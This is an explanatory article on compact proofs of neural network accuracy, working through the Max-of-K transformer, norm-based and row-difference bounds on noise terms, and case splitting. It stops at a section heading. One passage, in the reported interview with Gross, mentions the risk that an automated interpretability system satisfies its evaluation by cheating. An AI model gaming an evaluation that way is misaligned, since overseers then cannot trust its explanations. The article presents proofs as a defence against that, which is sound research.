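# Norm bounds and case analysis for interference terms in compact proofs of neural network performance

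## What a compact proof is and where its noise terms come from

A compact proof is a proof that a particular neural network reaches a stated level of performance, and it takes less computation to check than running the network on every possible input. Researchers who know roughly how the network arrives at its answers can save computation by replacing the network with a simpler account of what it does, then bounding how far the real network can differ from that account. The parts of the computation that the account leaves out are the noise terms. One way to bound a noise term is with a norm, a single number that caps how much a matrix of weights can amplify any input. This takes little computation, but the bound is often too loose for the guarantee to be useful. Splitting the inputs into cases and bounding each case separately gives a tighter guarantee but makes the proof longer.

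Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and tried it on very small networks. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's learned weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. Jason Gross, the lead author, said in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, that the project began as an attempt to get guarantees about networks and became a way of grading explanations of them. An explanation can sound right and still miss most of what a network does. Turning it into a proof gives two numbers to grade it by, the length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee.

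### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Fix a network M, a probability distribution D over pairs of an input t and its correct label l, and a scoring function f. The theorem then has the form

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

In words, the network's expected score is at least b. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives every input equal weight, the expected score is the fraction of inputs the network gets right. Gross and colleagues use this version throughout. The same template covers other distributions and, with a little more work, log-loss, the usual training measure. The guarantee concerns an average, so it does not by itself rule out rare but severe failures. But these proofs bound the score on separate groups of inputs before combining the results, so anyone who cares more about one group can give it more weight, though the bound may get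 much worse.

The proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and outputs a number. The other is an argument, Q, that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true expected score. Running C on the weights of M gives b, and the record of that run, together with Q, is the whole proof. In practice, C is ordinary PyTorch code and Q is mathematics on paper.

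Because Q covers any weights, the theorem is true even if the interpretation behind C is wrong. Suppose C is based on the idea that a network finds the largest number in a list, and someone runs C on a network that finds the smallest. C still outputs a valid lower bound, but the bound is near zero and therefore useless. A mistaken explanation makes the bound looser but never invalid, so the method can be used to grade explanations.

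Gross and colleagues measure tightness as b divided by the true accuracy. They measure proof length by the work of running C, either in floating-point operations or by how the work grows with the size of the model and its input. They ignore the length of Q, since any reasonable Q is far shorter than a list of the network's weights, and they leave out the effort of finding the proof. For example, when C uses a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into its main directions, they count only the work of checking that the pieces have the right form and multiply back to the original matrix. Q covers arithmetic on real numbers, but C runs in rounded computer arithmetic. They leave the rounding to future work and expect existing verification methods to handle it.

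*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which applies the philosophy of science to interpretability, describes C as a verifier that receives the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations produced by other methods. In their view, a good explanation improves the available trade-off between the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof.

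### Running every input, running none, and the line between

Two proofs are always available and require no insight. The first establishes that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every network and takes no computation to check. This is the standard example of a vacuous bound, one that is true but not useful. The second runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. Its bound equals the true accuracy, but the proof is as long as possible.

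A straight line joins them. If a network gets 990 of 1,000 equally likely inputs right, running it on 500 of those 990 and counting all other inputs as wrong proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. Running it on 250 proves at least 25%. Since the search for suitable inputs doesn't count as work, the bound can rise in proportion to the work until it reaches 99%, because no valid proof can give a bound above the true accuracy. Gross calls this the baseline of "no understanding in the proof". An explanation gets credit when it yields a proof above the line, meaning a better bound for the same work.

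Testing a network on a random sample works well for estimating average accuracy and takes little compute, but it doesn't show what happens on inputs outside the sample. Filan suggested in the interview that hard-to-find failures are the natural reason to want a proof. Gross agreed and gave another reason: if people hand the job of interpreting networks to a powerful automated system, they need a target that the system can't satisfy by cheating. A short proof with a tight bound is much easier to grade than a fluent description of what each neuron does.

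The aim is to shorten the record of the computation, not the description of the network. A network that always outputs the largest number in its input can be described in one word, "maximum", but that word doesn't show how these particular weights produce the maximum, and a checker would still have to establish that they do.

The line is an easy standard to beat, but it would be unfair to expect a proof to reach the far corner of the plot (perfect tightness at almost no length). With only enough compute for about one run of the network, Gross could think of nothing better than running it on a single input. Much of the region above the line is probably impossible for any proof to reach, and nobody has worked out where the best achievable curve lies.

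### The Max-of-K model

The networks in the 2024 experiments have a deliberately easy task, which is to output the largest number in a sequence of K whole numbers. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64 possible tokens (units of input) and 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose K = 4 because it was the longest sequence for which they could run the network on every input and know its true accuracy.

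The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with one layer that contains only a single attention head. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector of 32 numbers, and adds a second vector for the token's position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Mean accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 0.9992, or about 13,000 mistakes per network.

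At the last position in the sequence, the network computes 64 output scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. Its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. Three parts of the network contribute to the logits.

- The query-key part decides which tokens the network attends to. Leaving position aside, it amounts to a 64-by-64 table, the matrix product E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ, where E holds the embeddings and Q and K are learned query and key matrices. Each entry is the attention score that a given last token assigns to a given token in the sequence. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
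- The output-value part decides what attention to a token does. It is another 64-by-64 table, E V O U, built from the value, output and unembedding matrices. The row for token 40 lists what full attention to a 40 would add to each of the 64 logits.
- The direct path, E U, carries the last token straight to the logits without passing through attention.

Position adds a small correction to the query-key scores and another to the output-value part.

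The tables show that the network attends more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to. In the query-key table, the score barely depends on the last token and rises steadily with the size of the attended token, by about 1.24 per unit after the usual scaling. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each token gets about 3.4 times the weight of a token one smaller. In the sequence 12, 40, 5, 38, the token 40 gets about twelve times the weight of 38 and about 92% of the attention, and nearly all the rest goes to 38. In the output-value table, the diagonal entries are on average about 22 higher than the others, so attending to a 40 mostly raises the logit for the answer 40.

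The copying fails for tokens below about 7. This hardly matters, because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of tokens below 7.

A proof that uses even a small part of this account lands far above the straight line. Running the model on every input takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations. One proof by Gross and colleagues groups the inputs instead, takes about 2²⁵ operations, and certifies a mean accuracy of 95.3%. Running the model on just four inputs would take as many operations. Longer sequences make it infeasible to run every input. At K = 20, this would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3.

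"Attend to larger tokens and copy them" leaves out several parts of the model's behavior. The position corrections are small but not zero, the direct path adds entries of about 2.5 to the logits, and the query-key table only approximately follows the size pattern. The table's largest singular value, which measures how strongly a matrix acts along its main direction, is around 7,800 and belongs to that pattern. The next largest is around 13, so the pattern is about 600 times stronger than anything else in the table, but a proof still has to account for the remainder.

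### Why the leftovers take their worst possible value

Interpretability researchers usually check whether a component matters by ablation, which means overwriting its output, rerunning the network and seeing whether performance drops. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation with its value on another, randomly chosen input. Causal scrubbing applies resampling ablation systematically to everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation being tested. When Gross and colleagues zero-ablated the position correction to the attention scores, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so by this test the correction does nothing useful.

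The ablated network's score can't be used directly in a proof, because the theorem is about the network with the correction still in it, and the score doesn't show what the correction does on each input. One could compute the correction for every input, but the proof would no longer be compact. Instead, one can replace the correction with whichever value would hurt the network most, among those the proof has not ruled out. If the network still gives the right answer, it also does so with the real value. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

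Suppose the explained part of a network scores the right answer 10 above the next-highest answer, and the leftover part, the noise, can change that margin. If the proof shows that the noise changes the margin by at most 3, the input counts as correct. If it can only show a limit of 12, the input counts as wrong, even if the actual change never exceeds 1. Proofs often undercount correct inputs this way because noise usually consists of many small terms. A hundred terms of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but a proof that doesn't establish the signs must allow for 10.

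The worst case also has to be limited, or the bound becomes useless. The attention weights in the Max-of-K model are positive and add up to 1, and a worst case that used only this fact could put all the weight on a wrong token. The certified accuracy would then be 0%. Gross and colleagues therefore restrict the worst case to weights that resemble those the network can produce. They do this by constructing relaxed inputs, a smaller collection of partly fictitious inputs chosen so that each real input is no harder than one of them. For example, a relaxed input may combine the most damaging position effect with a set of tokens that never produces it. Checking the relaxed inputs covers all the real ones, but some relaxed inputs fail even though the model handles the corresponding real inputs correctly.

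Gross compared the burden to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts as a poison, even one that kills in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the structure that is there and very little on ruling out anything else. Gross told Filan that essentially all of a compact proof deals with error terms, both for Max-of-K and for later proofs about networks that multiply elements of a mathematical group.

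Worst-case ablation is thus a much harsher test than causal scrubbing, which Gross already considers pessimistic. Whether the extra harshness is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Resampling takes less effort if the goal is to learn which components usually matter. Gross expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look a lot like causal scrubbing, with a count of the computation added. The count is needed because an explanation consisting of the whole network passes any faithfulness test perfectly.

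### Inert residue and interference

In the interview with Filan, Gross separated two sources of noise that call for different remedies. One is inert residue, small numbers that do nothing useful anywhere in the network and more or less average out to zero. They remain because nothing in training pushed the network to remove them completely. They make a proof difficult because it must cover the worst case, where they might not average out. In principle, fine-tuning the network could shrink them, and Gross was advising projects that tried this.

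The other source is activity that is noise in the computation under study but can't simply be suppressed, because the network needs it elsewhere. Gross's simplest illustration is a collection of random vectors in a high-dimensional space. Any two are almost certainly close to perpendicular, but confirming this for the whole collection means comparing every pair, which takes a lot of computation.

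This second kind of noise is closely tied to superposition. Researchers often describe a network's internal state as a sum of features, each a direction that represents some property of the input. A 32-dimensional space can contain at most 32 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions is using superposition, and some of its feature directions cannot be perpendicular to each other. This causes interference, which means that a computation that reads the strength of one feature also picks up a contribution from others. For example, three features in a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart. If only the second is active, at strength 1, a reading along the first gives −0.5 instead of 0.

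Gross and colleagues (2024) describe their problem as "structureless" noise rather than superposition, meaning parts of the network that defy mechanistic understanding and whose combined effect they could not predict without multiplying everything out. Yet their model has the conditions for superposition, since 64 token embeddings share 32 dimensions. The output-value table has 64 rows and columns, but every entry passes through a 32-dimensional space, so it cannot be a perfect copying table with equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Attending to the token 40 must therefore disturb some other tokens' logits as well. Gross and colleagues found no bound for this table that took little computation, and they computed it in full in all their proofs.

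The two sources are also hard to separate in this model because the query-key and output-value parts use the same embeddings. To support copying, the embeddings must distinguish 64 tokens, so they must differ in more ways than size, and those other differences also affect the attention scores. Some of the leftover in the query-key table may therefore come from information needed for copying, even though the network attends correctly without that leftover. Adjusting the query and key matrices might remove it, but erasing the information from the embeddings would damage the copying.

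In larger networks, interference is likely to be the bigger obstacle. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed as an open problem how to get informative bounds for much larger models with what they call "superposition noise". *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) turns interference between learned features into an explicit error term for a small language model. The resulting bounds are informative within a single layer but vacuous for the whole model.

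## Bounding a product of noise matrices with norms

The Max-of-K model is small enough that every bound on a noise term can be compared with the true value, so its query-key table shows how loose each low-compute bound is. The table is a product of four matrices, E_q Q Kᵀ Ēᵀ. E_q holds the 64 token embeddings with the last position's vector added, and Ē holds the same embeddings with the average position vector added. Both are 64 by 32, and Q and K are 32 by 32. Gross and colleagues give the most detail for one of their 151 trained copies, seed 123. In its table, the main pattern (more attention to larger tokens) has a singular value of just over 7,440, and the next largest singular value is just under 15.

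A proof has to show that noise, meaning everything outside the main pattern, can't make the model attend to the wrong tokens. The relevant measure is the row difference, the largest gap between two entries in the same row. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged. Noise therefore does harm only when it raises a wrong token's score relative to the right one's, and it can't do so by more than the row difference.

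Before the model divides its scores by √32, a token scores about 7 higher than the next smaller token. Noise with a row difference of 7 could therefore, at worst, cancel the advantage that a 40 has over a 39.

### Peeling the main pattern off each factor

Multiplying out the table and subtracting the main pattern isolates the noise, but the multiplication takes on the order of v²d operations for v tokens and d dimensions, and the aim is to use fewer. Bounding the four original matrices directly takes few operations but gives a useless bound, because the matrices still contain the main pattern and any valid bound on the size of their product must be at least 7,440.

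Gross and colleagues instead split each factor into a simple part and a remainder. The simple parts have rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same row. Take a product of just two matrices, A = a + A′ and B = b + B′, where a and b have rank one. Then

AB = ab + aB′ + A′b + A′B′.

The first three terms each contain a rank-one factor, so they have rank at most one and take little work to compute exactly, which leaves only A′B′ to bound.

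The real table has four factors. Gross and colleagues first find the two directions that make up its main pattern, one on the last-token side and one on the attended-token side. They remove the matching part from E_q and from Ē, then remove the leading singular component of what remains in each. They also remove one leading component from each of Q and K. The embedding matrices now have three parts each, and Q and K have two each, so the expanded product has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. Of these, 35 contain a rank-one factor, and the proof computes their sum exactly. The last term, R, is the product of the four remainders.

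The checker doesn't need to confirm that these were the best directions to remove, because the equation stays true when any rank-one matrix is subtracted and added back. A poor choice only makes R larger.

R is small. Its largest entry is just over 1, and its row difference is just under 1.85, about a quarter of one step in token size. Across all 151 models, the row difference averages 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The entries of the four remainders roughly follow a bell curve, with no pattern that would obviously help a proof. The difficulty is proving that R is small without multiplying it out.

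### Operator norms and Frobenius norms

The operator norm bounds the row difference in a few lines. Pick a row r and two columns i and j, and let x be the vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The gap R[r,i] − R[r,j] is entry r of the vector Rx. No entry of a vector exceeds the vector's length, and R can stretch x by at most its operator norm, σ₁(R). Since x has length √2,

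row difference of R ≤ √2 · σ₁(R).

For seed 123, σ₁(R) is just under 7.6, which gives a bound of about 10.7. A checker can verify this bound in on the order of vd² operations by working with the factors of R, while multiplying out the table takes v/d times as many. That ratio is only 2 in this model, but it would be 50 in a model with 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions.

The bound is almost six times the true value because the operator norm covers every direction, while a row difference involves only one pair of tokens and one output entry. The direction that R stretches the most is generally a mix of many tokens, and the stretched vector spreads over many rows.

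Operator norms also bound a product, because if B stretches a vector by at most σ₁(B) and A stretches the result by at most σ₁(A), together they stretch it by at most σ₁(A)σ₁(B). The remainders have operator norms of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, so the bound on the row difference is about 43. To reach this bound, the most-stretched output of each matrix would have to line up exactly with the direction the next matrix stretches most, at all three junctions. This doesn't happen in the model, but the separate norms can't rule it out. The calculation also saves no computation here, since checking the operator norms of the separate factors takes order vd² as well.

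The Frobenius norm takes less computation than the operator norm. It is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the operator norm. Computing it takes one pass over the entries. For all four remainders, this takes on the order of vd operations, with about 2,000 multiplications for each embedding matrix. Gross and colleagues know of no better bound on the largest singular value that a checker can always verify faster than computing a full singular value decomposition.

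If the checker applies it to R as a whole, the bound is a reasonable 17, because the Frobenius norm of R is about 12. The checker can compute this norm without forming R, because the squared Frobenius norm of a product AB is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (AᵀA)(BBᵀ), and both AᵀA and BBᵀ are only 32 by 32. However, computing them takes order vd² operations, so the method no longer saves computation.

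To keep that advantage, the checker has to take the norm of each remainder separately, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The four norms are roughly 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product before rounding is 1,932, and the bound on the row difference is 2,732. A bound that large would allow the noise to outweigh a gap of about 390 tokens, but the model has only 64 tokens. Each remainder's Frobenius norm is only about two and a half to three times its operator norm, but over four factors these ratios multiply to about 64.

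Gram iteration gives a series of bounds between the Frobenius norm and the operator norm. It repeatedly replaces a matrix W with WᵀW, takes the Frobenius norm of the result and then takes the root that undoes the squaring. Squaring makes the largest singular value dominate any smaller ones. A matrix with 32 singular values all equal to 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 5.7 and an operator norm of 1. One round gives a bound of about 2.4, two give 1.5 and three give 1.2. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that every round gives a valid upper bound on the operator norm and that the bounds converge to it.

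*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) implements the method in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and gives a machine-checked proof that the number the program returns is an upper bound on the operator norm. The program adds up the errors from rescaling and truncating numbers, so they can't make the result too low.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows how loose norm bounds compound in deeper networks. Its certificates guarantee that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged, and they depend on the norm of every layer. On the networks in that work, the standard closed-form bounds overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all the layers, the overestimate grew to a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, which would have made every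 certificate vacuous. Gram iteration removes most of this excess.

It would help less with the Max-of-K remainders. Applied to the four factors, it could lower the bound from 2,732 towards 43 but no further, because it converges to the factors' separate operator norms. Squaring the embedding remainders also takes order vd² operations, and with that much computation the checker could get a bound of 10.7.

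### The row-difference inequality

All these norms measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector, while the proof needs only the gaps within a row. Gross and colleagues found a better bound by working with the gaps directly. For a row vector a and a matrix B,

max over i, j of [(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ] ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| · (row difference of row k of B).

The gap on the left equals Σₖ aₖ(B[k,i] − B[k,j]). The columns i and j must be the same for every k, but choosing the worst pair separately for each k can only increase the total. If aₖ is positive, the worst pair contributes aₖ times the row difference of row k. If aₖ is negative, swapping i and j gives the same result with |aₖ| in place of aₖ.

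A two-by-two example shows when the inequality is tight and when it isn't. Let B have the rows (3, 1) and (2.8, 1), with row differences of 2 and 1.8. If a = (0.5, 0.5), then aB = (2.9, 1), and the gap of 1.9 equals the bound, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.8. If a = (0.5, −0.5), then aB = (0.1, 0). The gap is 0.1, but the bound is still 1.9, because taking absolute values discards the signs that make the two rows nearly cancel.

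To bound a product of two matrices A and B, the checker applies the inequality to each row of A and keeps the largest result. The row differences of B are the same for every row of A, so the checker computes them once. The total work is about one pass over each matrix.

R has four factors, so some of them have to be multiplied together first. The product can be split in two at three places, and a proof can use whichever split gives the best bound. One option is to multiply the first three remainders into a 64-by-32 matrix and leave the last one as B. This takes order vd² operations and never produces a 64-by-64 table. For seed 123, the inequality gives a bound of 7.94, better than the 10.7 from the exact operator norm of R. Removing two leading components from all four matrices, instead of only from the embeddings, lowers the bound to 5.67.

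This bound corresponds to a specific fact about the network, unlike a norm. Each row of the last remainder contains the 64 tokens' values along one of the 32 coordinates of the embedding space. With the leading components removed, no two tokens differ much along any coordinate. Gross and colleagues have no comparable explanation of how the first three matrices combine, so the proof has to multiply them out.

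They also tried separating the average row of A, whose contribution a proof can compute exactly, and applying absolute values only to the deviations from it. This gave 8.05 and 5.66 instead of 7.94 and 5.67. The peeling had already removed nearly everything the rows had in common, leaving the average row of R with a length of 0.025.

The inequality can also run through the whole chain without any matrix-by-matrix multiplication. The checker starts with the 32 row differences of the last remainder and treats them as a vector. It multiplies this vector by the absolute values of the entries of the third remainder, then by those of the second and the first, and takes the largest of the 64 numbers that come out. In symbols, for factors A₀, A₁, A₂ and A₃,

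row difference of A₀A₁A₂A₃ ≤ largest entry of |A₀| |A₁| |A₂| δ,

where δ lists the row differences of A₃ and the bars mean absolute values entry by entry. The proof repeats the two-matrix argument and uses the triangle inequality, which says that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values.

This recursive version reads each weight about once, so the compute it needs is proportional to the number of weights. For seed 123 it gives a bound of 97.06, equivalent to about 14 steps in token size. This is 28 times tighter than the product of Frobenius norms, which takes similar compute, but still 17 times looser than 5.67. Using the recursive version for the query-key part cuts the certified accuracy by more than half.

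The table lists the bounds for seed 123 from tightest to loosest. The compute figures cover only the noise term, since every proof also has to handle the explained part.

| Bound on the row difference of R | Value | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, by multiplying out R | under 1.85 | v²d |
| Twice the largest absolute entry of R | just over 2 | v²d |
| Row-difference inequality, two components removed from all four factors | 5.67 | vd² |
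| Row-difference inequality | 7.94 | vd² |
| √2 × operator norm of R | 10.7 | vd² |
| √2 × Frobenius norm of R | 17 | vd² |
| √2 × product of the factors' operator norms | 43 | vd² |
| Recursive row difference | 97 | vd |
| √2 × product of the factors' Frobenius norms | 2,732 | vd |

Seed 123 is typical in this respect. Across all the models, the average bound is 11.8 from the operator norm of R, 46.8 from the product of operator norms and 2,670 from the product of Frobenius norms. The last two vary little from model to model, with standard deviations below 10% of their averages. The true row difference varies much more, so the bounds that take the least compute barely reflect whether a particular model is noisy.

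### Where the looseness comes from

Suppose two matrices share an inner dimension of 32 and all their entries have size 0.1, some positive and some negative. Each entry of their product is a sum of 32 smaller products, each of size 0.01. If these terms all have the same sign, the sum has size 0.32. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and the sum typically has size about 0.01 × √32, or 0.06. A sum as large as 0.2 occurs less than 0.4% of the time, and the full 0.32 about once in two billion tries. But a bound that uses only the sizes of the entries must allow for 0.32, because it doesn't take the signs into account.

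The same arithmetic explains most of the size of R's entries. Judging by their Frobenius norms, the embedding remainders have entries of about 0.22 and the remainders of Q and K have entries of about 0.14. Each entry of R is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 products of four such numbers, and each product is around 0.00095 in magnitude. If the products all had the same sign, they would add up to about 31. With random signs, the total would be about 181 times smaller, or 0.17. R has a Frobenius norm of 12 and 4,096 entries, so the actual root-mean-square size of an entry is about 0.19.

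The weights therefore cancel almost as well as random numbers would, but the recursive bound doesn't account for this because it takes absolute values at each multiplication, which discards the signs. The bound of 7.94 takes absolute values at one multiplication and the bound of 97 at three, so each extra one loosens the bound by a factor of about 3.5. At that rate, ten more would loosen it by a factor of more than 200,000. In *Compact Proofs*, a talk at the Topos Institute, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) attribute the growth from 1.8 to 97 to errors compounding for lack of known structure.

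The product of Frobenius norms fails for a related reason. For random matrices with an inner dimension of 32, multiplying two Frobenius norms overstates the norm of the product by a factor of about √32, which compounds to about 181 over three multiplications. In the model, the product of the norms is 1,932 and the norm of the product is 12, a factor of about 160. The bound is looser by another factor of 9 because it uses a norm over all 4,096 entries to bound the difference between two of them.

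Numerical analysts have long faced the same mismatch in rounding errors. When a computer adds up n products, each step introduces a relative error of at most u. The classical worst-case bound on the total error grows in proportion to n, but a long-standing rule of thumb says the error grows like √n. For a million terms, these growth rates differ by a factor of 1,000. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which applies this theory to tests of low-precision GPU code, notes that √n fits observed errors far better.

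The √n rule is rigorous only under an assumption about randomness. In 2019, Nicholas Higham and Théo Mary assumed that rounding errors are independent with mean zero and derived a bound that holds with high probability. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) calls this assumption useful, if not always realistic. A later form of the bound holds without this assumption if the computer rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities. The √n rule remains a rule of thumb for ordinary deterministic rounding.

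The weights of a trained network, like deterministic rounding errors, are fixed numbers, and the theorem has to hold for those particular numbers. A proof can't assume that their signs are random just because they look random. The alternatives are to check the signs, which requires computation, or to accept a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, for instance by sampling entries of the product.

### Replacing the remainders with random numbers

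Gross and colleagues tested how close R comes to pure noise. In each of 100 trials, they replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values, multiplied the matrices and measured the row difference. Shuffling the existing entries gave a row difference of 1.31 ± 0.13, and drawing new ones from a normal distribution gave 1.31 ± 0.14. The real value of nearly 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders aren't pure noise.

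The excess is visible in the entries of R, which tend to be larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative, where the last token and the attended token are both large. Gross and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training data. In a random sequence whose maximum is 60, the next-largest number is on average about 15 lower, while for a maximum of 8 the average gap is only about 2. A little noise in the attention scores therefore rarely changes the answer when the maximum is large, so training does less to shrink those entries. Part of the excess may also arise because shuffling breaks the link between the first and last factors, which come from the same embeddings.

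On this account, the structure in R is a leftover with no function. Its effect is also small compared with the slack in the bounds, since the real row difference is 40% above the random one, while the recursive bound is more than 50 times the real value. But the effect is large enough to make a simple statistical argument fail. Treating the remainders as random and allowing three standard deviations would give a limit of about 1.70, which is below the true row difference.

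### Why not multiply the matrices out?

In the interview with Gross, Filan objected that multiplying four matrices takes very little work compared with running the network on every input, so a proof could just multiply them and use the exact value of 1.85. Gross agreed that this wouldn't be so bad, even for a large model with a vocabulary of 50,000. With 1,000 dimensions, order v²d would mean about 2.5 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. Bounding the product with norms saves very little computation in the Max-of-K model, but it is useful as a test of whether a proof can bound noise without calculating it.

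Gross replied that the option disappears once there are nonlinear functions between the matrices. The most common simple example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, a network with a ReLU layer still acts as a fixed product of matrices. But another input may switch on a different set of neurons, which changes the product. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 10³⁰. Filan suggested that covering them all would amount to running the network on every input, and Gross agreed.

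Factor-by-factor bounds remain valid in such networks because ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. The product of the layers' operator norms therefore still bounds the factor by which the network can increase the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives this upper bound for networks built from linear layers and activation functions that, like ReLU, never increase distances. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses the same idea to track an error through the network, multiplying it at each layer by the most that layer can stretch a difference.

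These bounds lose accuracy at every layer, just as the bounds on R do at every multiplication. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases no short, human-readable explanation exists for why random errors do not build up across a network. In the seminar talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross remarks that most existing work glosses over small noise, and asks whether anyone wants an explanation of it. A proof can do without such an explanation if it divides the inputs into groups on which the network behaves simply enough to calculate, but it then needs a separate calculation for each group.

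## Choosing which inputs to split into cases and which to maximise over

The number of cases depends on which variables the proof tracks. In the Max-of-K model, five variables can affect whether the network gets an input right: the largest token, the final token (which sets the attention scores and feeds the direct path), the other tokens, their order, and the output token (the wrong answer that might beat the right one). A proof can split on a variable, doing a separate calculation for each value, or assume the worst value and do one calculation that covers them all.

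Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a margin of 12 when the largest token is 60 and 4 when it is 20. Noise can reduce the margin by up to 5 in the first case and up to 2 in the second. A proof that splits on the largest token is left with margins of at least 7 and 2, so it certifies both cases as correct. A proof that doesn't split must subtract the largest noise, 5, from the smallest margin, 4, so it can't certify either case.

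### A budget for splits

With a vocabulary of 64, each split on a token multiplies the number of cases by 64. Two splits give 4,096 cases, three give 262,144, and four give 16.8 million, the total number of inputs at K = 4. With a vocabulary of 50,000, two splits give 2.5 billion cases and three give 125 trillion.

Gross told Filan that the search for a proof starts from a limit on its length, such as "at most cubic in the vocabulary size", which allows three splits. Gross then goes through the parts of the network and looks for the splits that capture the most variation within that limit. One step of a proof may split on the final token, the largest token and the largest of the others, while another splits on the final token, the largest token and the output token.

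All the proofs for this model split into cases by the largest token. The network receives its tokens as 64 unrelated labels, so the input format gives no evidence that the network processes 40 and 41 similarly.

Running a network on a whole dataset takes work proportional to the number of weights times the number of data points. Gross aims for work proportional to the sum of the two, which amounts to one pass over the weights and one over the data.

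The table shows how three proofs by Gross and colleagues (2024) treat each variable. The accuracies are averages over the 151 trained networks, with standard deviations.

| | Brute force | Cubic | Sub-cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest token | split | split | split |
| Final token | split | split | split |
| Other tokens | split on each one | split on one token that stands in for all | worst among those well below the largest |
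| Order | split | worst | worst |
| Output token | split | worst, mostly term by term | worst, term by term after a correction |
| Operations | about 2⁴⁷ | about 2²⁵ | about 2²¹ |
| Certified accuracy | 99.92 ± 0.15% | 95.3 ± 0.9% | 70.2 ± 3.3% |

### Brute force

The brute-force proof treats every sequence as a separate case. There are vᵏ sequences of length k, and the network computes v logits for each, so the computation grows as vᵏ⁺¹kd, where d is the number of dimensions.

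To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the numbers that have to be looked up because the proof doesn't explain them. A brute-force proof treats the network as a table of 64 logits for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers.

### The cubic proof

Gross told Filan that knowing the network gets the right answer by attending to one token, the largest, is enough to stop the proof from growing exponentially with input length. The proof treats everything else as error.

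The attention head outputs a weighted average. Fix the largest token, the final token and one wrong answer. Let vᵢ be the amount by which full attention to the token in position i would favor the wrong answer over the right one, and let wᵢ be the exponential of that token's attention score. The head then favors the wrong answer by

s = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A negative s means that the head favors the right answer.

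The positions that hold neither the largest token nor the final one are free, and a proof has to cover everything that could fill them. It doesn't need to try every combination, because some worst case has the same token in all the free positions. To see why, rearrange the formula as

Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − s) = 0.

This sum has one term per position. Among the tokens in the free positions, we choose the one with the largest w(v − s) and copy it into every free position. No term gets smaller, so the sum is now at least 0, which means the new sequence favors the wrong answer by at least s. Position doesn't affect the choice of token, because it multiplies every token's weight by the same factor. Gross and colleagues prove the result by changing two positions at a time.

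For example, take a three-token sequence that ends with its largest token, which has weight 1 and value −20. One free position holds token A, with weight 0.3 and value 30, and the other holds token B, with weight 0.1 and value 40. Then

- with A and B, s = (−20 + 9 + 4) / 1.4 = −5;
- with A twice, s = (−20 + 18) / 1.6 = −1.25;
- with B twice, s = (−20 + 8) / 1.2 = −10.

The mixed sequence falls between the other two. B favors the wrong answer more strongly than A does, but A is more harmful because it draws more attention away from the largest token. The token with the most harmful value therefore isn't always the worst case.

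Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains at most three distinct tokens: the largest token, the final token and one other. The sequence (12, 40, 5, 38) has two pure neighbors, (12, 40, 12, 38) and (5, 40, 5, 38). If the network is correct on both, it is also correct on the original.

The proof uses this to count sequences in bulk. Suppose the largest token is 40, the final token is 12, and two of the first three positions are free to hold any token below 40. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such sequences. The proof tries each of the 40 smaller tokens in both free positions at once. If only 38 and 39 fail, any mixture of the other 38 tokens is safe, so the proof counts 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences as correct. It counts the remaining 468 as wrong, although only 12 of them have just 38s and 39s in the free positions. For example, it counts a sequence with a 39 and a 3 as wrong because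 a sequence with two 39s fails.

#### Order and output token

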